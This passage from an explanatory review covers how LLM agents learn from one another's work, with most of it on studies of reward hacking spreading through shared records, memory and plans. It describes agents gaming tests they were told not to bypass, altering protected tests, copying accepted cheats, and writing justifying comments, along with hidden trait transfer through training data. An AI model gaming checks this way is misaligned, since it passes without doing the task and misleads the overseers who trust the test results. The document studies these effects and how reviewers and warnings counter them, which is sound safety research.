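Samanta and colleagues print a debate about a driver who has used 4 gallons of petrol over 100 miles and has a 12-gallon tank. One agent correctly calculates a range of 300 miles, but the other two settle on 48, which becomes the majority answer. Under MACA, the two traces that reach 48 become good examples, and DPO trains the model away from the only correct trace.

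Such cases are common. Across 742 problems, 68.0% of majority responses and 28.1% of minority responses were right. Yet the wrong majority labels did surprisingly little damage. Across eight model-dataset pairs, single agents averaged 51.5% after DPO with majority labels and 49.1% after DPO with the true answers. The trained agents also all solved the petrol problem. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so many good examples of division in other problems can outweigh a bad example about petrol.

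That only works if the agents make different mistakes. If most of them share a misconception, the bad examples all reinforce it. Copies of one model are especially likely to share misconceptions. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used a model from physics to separate the bias that agents share from their influence on one another. Even in the group whose agents influenced one another most, the shared bias was about eight times as strong as that influence, so their agreement came more from the bias than from their interaction.

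A majority vote among different models can be less accurate than one of those models alone. Before Feng and colleagues trained their three models, a vote among them solved 25.8% of the MATH problems, while Qwen alone solved 32.6%. Their mathematical explanation of the method doesn't cover this case, because they assume that the reference starts better than every individual model and can only improve. Taken literally, the explanation implies that all the models eventually become perfect, but in practice the gains levelled off within five passes.

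If correct answers are available for some problems, a group can use them to learn when to distrust its majority. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes an auditor that learns from debates containing both a right and a wrong line of reasoning. It sees where the two diverge and learns to prefer the right one. The number of agents supporting each side varies across the examples, so the auditor can't succeed by relying on that number.

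Training towards agreement could also eliminate disagreement within a group. Subramaniam and colleagues worked on this problem in *Multiagent Finetuning* (January 2025), an early attempt to train on debates. They trained copies of one model on different data from the debates, with some copies specialising in first answers and others in criticism. The copies stayed more varied and kept improving for more rounds than a single model trained on its own output.

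MACA made agents agree more. With Qwen-2B on grade-school problems, the share of debates that ended unanimously rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. The agents still kept their ability to find different solutions. On MATH, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts was right rose by up to 22.4 points, although some of that gain again came from fewer answers running out of tokens. Two further rounds of debate and training typically added only one to three points each.

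### What the student absorbs

A student trained on traces could learn to reason, or only to write text that looks like reasoning. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* directly tests how much the traces contribute. The teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, was a stronger model rather than a peer. It completed 2,322 tasks on websites, and a smaller student, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the teacher's actions and different amounts of its reasoning.

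| Reasoning in the student's training data | Success on 381 new web tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete traces | 41.5% |
| No traces, only actions | 33.6% |
| Traces cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Traces cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |
| No training at all | 31.0% |

Most of the gain from training comes from complete traces. Traces averaged about 1,000 characters, so the shorter versions stopped mid-thought. The suggested explanation for their poor results is that the student learned to stop there too. If so, the student was copying the form of the traces even where that hurt its performance. The gap between no traces and 500-character traces is only ten tasks, which could easily be chance, but the 250-character result is more convincing.

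The student trained on complete traces also improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on business software it had never seen in training. This is good evidence that it learned something general. But the trace ablation covers only the original kind of web task, so the student may have transferred what it learned from the actions, such as how to fill in forms, more than any reasoning.

Training on deliberately corrupted traces separates form from content more clearly. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), small models learned to solve generated arithmetic word problems whose steps a program can check. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training, but never wrote a valid trace. Other models trained on traces in which 10% of the tokens in certain sentences were shuffled. They were almost as accurate as models trained on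 clean traces, even on unfamiliar problems, but none of their traces were valid either.

So a student can learn to produce right answers from traces whose steps are nonsense. The student may still be reasoning internally in ways the trace doesn't show. These models were also about the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and handled a single type of problem. Results could differ for large models already trained on some mathematics.

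A larger model's reasoning can also get worse as its answers improve. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined individual steps in medical reasoning before and after distillation. On 784 questions that the model answered correctly both times, the share of judged steps that contained an error rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Any method that selects traces by their final answers, whether the label comes from a checker or a majority vote, can therefore train the student on bad steps.

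Other findings suggest that students do learn some of a trace's content. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), the sentences a student attended to most matched its teacher's more closely after training, although the two may use the same sentence differently. How the trace was produced also matters. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), students did better when the model writing the traces could use the correct answers to repair its failed attempts than when it always saw the answer and only had to justify it. A justification can leave out the search for a method, which a student would need on a new problem.

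Length is one formal feature that students clearly pick up. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that distilled students can inherit long and unnecessary reasoning from their teachers. MACA's agents, by contrast, wrote responses 22% to 36% shorter than before, probably because traces that exceeded the token limit could not count toward a majority.

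### Hiding an instruction can build it in

*AgentPSO* leaves peers' skills out of the peer observation so that agents won't copy the wording. Training a model's weights on the traces without the instruction has almost the opposite effect.

Suppose Agent B's skill tells it to check each result by putting it back into the problem, and B's traces contain these checks. Someone removes the skill and trains the model on the problems and traces alone:

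loss = −log p(y | x), where B wrote y with both the skill and x in its prompt

The model has to predict the checks without any instruction to make them, so it learns to check results unprompted. This is *context distillation*. The model learns the behavior that B's skill produces without ever seeing the skill. If the instruction had stayed in the training prompt, the model could have learned to check only when told to.

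This is useful if the instruction was good. But a habit of printing bare numbers to satisfy a checker would pass into the weights the same way, and removing it would take more training, whereas an agent with a skill file could delete the line.

An instruction given to a teacher model can influence a student trained on the teacher's traces, even when it has no visible effect on those traces. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and then had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal. In their experiments, this depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same model or closely matched ones.

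Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is real but fragile. They had Qwen and Gemma models write 10,000 number sequences under such an instruction, discarded any that contained anything else, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them without the instruction. They mostly trained with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

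W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the *rank* r limits how complex it can be.

Before training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. It also depended on the prompt, since the rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's standard opening prompt and named the wolf only 12.9% of the time without it. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

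Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Still, wolves appeared in up to 97.9% of the student's answers when it both trained and answered under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The effect was also reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether LoRA is responsible for the effect in those models.

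The right conditions are fairly common in peer training. MACA's agents are copies of one model, train with LoRA at ranks of up to 128, and use the same prompt format throughout. They have no separate instructions, so they have little to pass on. Agents like *AgentPSO*'s, which share a backbone model but each have a different skill, would have more to pass on. Training that model on their traces might transfer some of the skills' influence even after the skills and any sentences quoting them were removed. Nief and colleagues tested whether numbers could carry preferences for animals, trees and bands, so we don't yet know whether reasoning traces can spread problem-solving habits in the same way.

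## How cheating spreads through shared work and correctness labels

Hiding instructions doesn't stop bad tactics from spreading, because agents can pick them up from one another's work. Correctness labels can even reinforce these tactics by marking work that uses them as correct. *AgentPSO*'s agents rely on such labels when they compare traces, so a faulty check would lead them to favour the wrong traces.

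Suppose the checker for the treasure-chest problem accepts 225 gems instead of 595. It would mark Agent A's muddled algebra right and Agent B's sound reasoning wrong. B may then revise its skill to work more like A, or it may work out which answer passes and give 225 whenever a chest holds 175 diamonds. The second response would be reward hacking, since B would pass without solving the problem.

Real checks have flaws too. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating more reliable checkers, cites an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three widely used coding benchmarks, because agents could alter the environment where the official tests ran. A group that improves itself against such a check gets better at exploiting the flaw.

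### A test that correct code can't pass

For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests it could run. One test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed one test or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke the rules to make the faulty test pass.

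Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, the system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. It therefore accepted the cheats and rejected the correct programs.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of team agents in the first round, when the record was still empty. The team instructions included a sentence saying that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, and Vaid found that this sentence accounted for the difference. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading the sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who hadn't read it.

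Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record held only honest work. These figures appear to come from live teams, where the record depended on what teammates had happened to do. If some problems invite more cheating than others, agents working on them would both see more cheats and commit more, which would exaggerate the effect of seeing one. A later experiment avoided this by planting the records:

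| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The effect is still large, and a single example produces most of it. GPT-5.6 Luna's 44% rate with no cheat visible matches its rate with the acceptance sentence alone.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so it probably didn't avoid cheating just because it couldn't see how to pass. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why it behaved differently, but tested only one model from Anthropic.

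### Permission or method

A cheating solution that is labeled correct could influence other agents in two ways. The label could suggest that the group tolerates the tactic, and the code could show them how to pass a test that a legitimate solution fails. Correcting the label removes the apparent permission, but other agents can still see the method in the code.

The acceptance sentence is evidence that agents treated acceptance as permission, since those that read it beside an empty record had no method to copy. It may also have given them an incentive by showing which result counted. Changing the label on an identical cheat is a better test. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents cheated, compared with 68% when Vaid added a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. The agents could check whether the tactic worked by running the visible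 tests, so they hardly needed the label for that. The 28-point drop more likely came from the lost approval or the penalty.

Permission can also matter when there is no method to learn. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as purchasing assistants under an environmental regulation. Compliant suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others, and any model could break the rule by picking a cheaper one. Hearing that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models, by 41 and 28 points. Hearing that a peer had paid a fine had larger effects. Under weak enforcement, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%.

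Many agents cheated without approval, which suggests that cheating spread because the record showed them a method. More than two-thirds still cheated after the audit line, and most copied a cheat that the record had labelled rejected from the start. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated anyway. Showing single agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet raised cheating from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no difference.

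Agents sometimes cheat even when no peer has permitted it or shown them how. After seeing six teammates submit honest code that failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, though they had learned from those teammates only that honest work would fail. No agents cheated in teams of the same size with an empty record.

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reports results that fit less easily with the idea that cheating spreads. Zhang gave three frontier models software repairs in which a protected test contradicted the correct behaviour. Some attempts began with a message saying another agent had altered the test without penalty. No model altered it in any of these 53 attempts. One of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol, did cheat more after seeing accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments. Altering a test takes no special skill, so not knowing how can't explain why the models left it alone. A report of a peer's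 success may influence models less than accepted code in a record that the whole team uses.

However, Zhang's samples are small, with three to seven attempts per model in each set-up. Most attempts also included an explicit instruction not to treat a peer's unpunished behaviour as authorisation. A forged message granting permission to alter the test was slightly more effective than the report about a peer, leading to three forbidden edits in 52 attempts, two of them by Sol.

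### Warnings work best before acceptance

An honest agent can greatly reduce the spread of cheating by speaking up early. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 18. In teams where one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning, and 2 with two warnings.

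The same kind of warning had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record labelled it accepted. The message's placement also mattered. When an honest agent's note appeared in the record above that agent's code, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

Adding a note beside the accepted cheat in the record to acknowledge that the test was faulty reduced cheating from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Nobody has tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop agents from copying it.

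### Cheating can transfer to new problems

To see whether agents would keep cheating, Vaid gave them a second problem with an empty record. When both problems came in one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. With 84 agents in each group, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 24 to 52 percentage points. The first record was still in the conversation, so agents could use it again without storing anything.

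When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This difference could easily be chance (its interval runs from about −3 to 17 points). The result is mildly reassuring about methods that pass on lessons as text. But nobody selected these notes by score. A method that keeps the highest-scoring skills would favour any note that recommended the cheat, as long as the faulty check produced the scores.

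Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

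On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though every network had a cheater planted in it, so the spread depends heavily on the task. This doesn't contradict the 70% carry-over. Each agent in the networks worked on only one problem, so different agents must have worked on the second.

In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. The agents had taken a general idea from an example and applied it in their own way, which is what a group would want them to do with a good idea. Transfer to new problems shows that an agent has learned something general, but not that it was worth learning. A cheating agent will also pass the transfer test if the new problems are graded with the same faulty check.

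If a group also trains on its accepted work, the tactic could end up in the model's weights. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting harm.

### Code, memory and plans

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead started with agents that had learned to cheat during training. They trained small open models on synthetic documents about ways to cheat software tests, then rewarded them for passing tests that code could trick into reporting success. The documents described these tricks as misaligned behaviour, but the models learned to use them anyway.

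Hu and colleagues showed the work of two of these models, the *sources*, to 14 models without this training. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check that the tricks couldn't affect. A manual review of 400 submissions counted as cheats confirmed all of them.

The other models never saw the sources' instructions, but they could still receive the tactic through code written for other problems, a shared memory of past submissions and results, or a plan for the current problem. The table gives results for some of them with one source, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

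| Receiving model | Five examples of code | Shared memory | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0% | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 16.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

The code and memory columns show the share of submissions in which the model cheated, while the plans column shows the share of problems on which it cheated at least once in up to 16 attempts, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Still, a small model's cheating clearly spread to much stronger models, and to problems the source's examples didn't cover.

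Llama-3.3-70B never picked up the cheating tactic from code or memory, but it cheated on 41% of problems when the source wrote the plan. It never cheated when the planner hadn't learned to. A plan is in effect a peer's instruction for one problem, and the coder was prompted to carry it out. Hiding peers' instructions would therefore close one route by which cheating spreads to models that readily follow instructions but rarely imitate their peers.

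The form of a cheat also affected how far it spread. The Qwen source put its cheat in a separate file that looked like ordinary test set-up. The other source, Gemma-3-12B, used a bare command with no apparent connection to the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6% of submissions after seeing five examples of the Qwen source's code, and in 15.2% after seeing five of Gemma's.

A low cheating rate can be misleading. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the tactic on its first attempt. But on problems where that attempt failed and it received the test output, it then cheated in 14.5% of cases after three examples and 24.9% after ten. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may also have a low rate because it can't carry out the tactic.

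The model rankings also differ between the two studies. Claude Opus 4.7 copied more than almost any other model in Hu and colleagues' study, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. These are different versions, tested with different tricks. Vaid's instructions also forbade cheating, while Hu and colleagues didn't mention it in their prompts to the receiving coders.

### When a cheat multiplies

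Hu and colleagues next tested whether cheating would continue without the source. They built chains in which each agent's passing work served as examples for the next agent, and only the first agent saw the source's code. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating ones. On hard problems, cheating often persisted, and in some chains it grew.

Whether a rare cheat spreads or dies out depends on how readily agents copy it and how often they succeed honestly:

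R = k × θ₁ / u₀

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ₁ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u₀ is the chance that it passes without cheating when none of them is. At each step, the share of cheats among passing submissions is multiplied by about R, so it grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. The formula assumes that agents never cheat unless they see a cheat, and it holds only while cheats are rare. A cheat that is already common can spread even when R is below 1.

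Suppose agents see five examples and have a 10% chance of cheating after seeing one cheat. If they solve 80% of problems honestly, R is about 0.6 and the cheat dies out. If the problems are harder and they solve only 25% honestly, R is 2, so the share of cheats roughly doubles at first. Cheating spreads in the second case because agents produce fewer honest solutions for the next agent to see, not because they are more willing to cheat.

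For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the examples included comments justifying the cheat, and below 1 when they did not. These comments became more common and more persuasive as the chains went on, probably because agents were more likely to copy code that came with a convincing justification. After six steps, Gemini's version of the Gemma source's trick spread much more readily than the original. Qwen3-235B cheated in 66.9% of submissions after seeing five examples of Gemini's version, compared with 12.1% after seeing five examples of the original.

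Adding honest work can reverse the growth of cheating. Hu and colleagues mixed correct solutions into what Gemini's chains passed on, and predicted that cheating would start to decline once correct solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating persisted at 36% and declined at 53%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third step.

### Reviewing work before others see it

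A group can also filter out cheats. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review on coders that received the Qwen source's plans. In *self-review*, the coder had to check whether its code solved the problem or only exploited the tests, and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced cheating in every coder they tested, but most still cheated sometimes.

A separate reviewer blocked most cheats. When reviewers could also send work back with comments, all of those tested reduced the number of cheats in the final submissions, and several brought it to zero or close to it. But most reviewers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so a false label can mislead the reviewer as well as the agents.

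Even reviewers that let almost no cheats through rejected some correct solutions, which wastes good work and removes some of the honest examples that dilute the cheats. In the mathematical model, review multiplies R by the share of cheats the reviewer accepts, divided by the share of honest passing work it accepts. A reviewer that accepts 20% of cheats and 80% of honest passing work would cut R from 3.4 to 0.85, which is low enough for a rare cheat to die out.

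That calculation assumes that later agents never see rejected work. In Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer, the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated. The comparison suggests that a reviewer should control what enters the shared record, not just label it. Hu and colleagues didn't test reviewers along their chains, so the benefit there is still a prediction.

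Assigning work by past success can also favor cheaters. When coordinating models chose among four coders based on their records, several picked the cheating coder more often than they picked an honest version of the same model. The coordinators didn't cheat, but giving a cheating agent more work exposes the other agents to more of its code.

### A lineage that cheated less

Selecting agents by score doesn't always make them cheat more. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built a system that repeatedly rewrote a research agent's code, including the parts that search for solutions and manage memory. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, each building on the one before. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for a version from midway through the run and 32% for the final one. An agent that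 people had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

The system used one score to guide an agent's work and another to decide whether to keep its code. While working on a task, the agent saw a public score and used it to improve its solution. It then submitted one solution, which the system scored on private data the agent never saw. The system kept a rewrite of the agent's code only if the rewrite raised the average private score across all the tasks. Exploiting flaws in the public score would not help an agent unless the same flaws affected the private one. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so selecting by that score could have kept them.

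Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on tasks that involved writing faster routines for graphics chips, a kind of task that played no part in the selection. The agent saw how fast each routine ran in isolation. The researchers then used the routine in training a real model and counted it as reward hacking if it had seemed faster in isolation but crashed during training or lost more than half of its speed gain.

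By this definition, an agent can reward hack unintentionally, by writing a routine that works badly outside the test. Part of the fall may therefore reflect better engineering. The sample was also small, with 38 combinations of a routine and a training set-up, so the fall amounts to about nine cases. Treating the two rates as independent gives a 95% interval for the fall of roughly 2 to 45 percentage points.

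Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which rewrites caused the change. The final agent's prompts included a reminder that private data would determine its score and that it should prefer robust solutions, which may have helped regardless of how rewrites were selected. They didn't report a second run that selected rewrites by the public score, which would have shown how much the separation mattered. The separation was also incomplete, because the agent that wrote the rewrites could see earlier versions' private scores. A longer search might have found ways to exploit those scores too.

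*AgentPSO* separates its signals less thoroughly. Its agents practise on one set of problems and keep the skills that score best on another, but the same checker apparently grades both. New problems can expose an agent that has memorised an answer, but detecting one that has learned to exploit the checker requires a second check without the same flaw.
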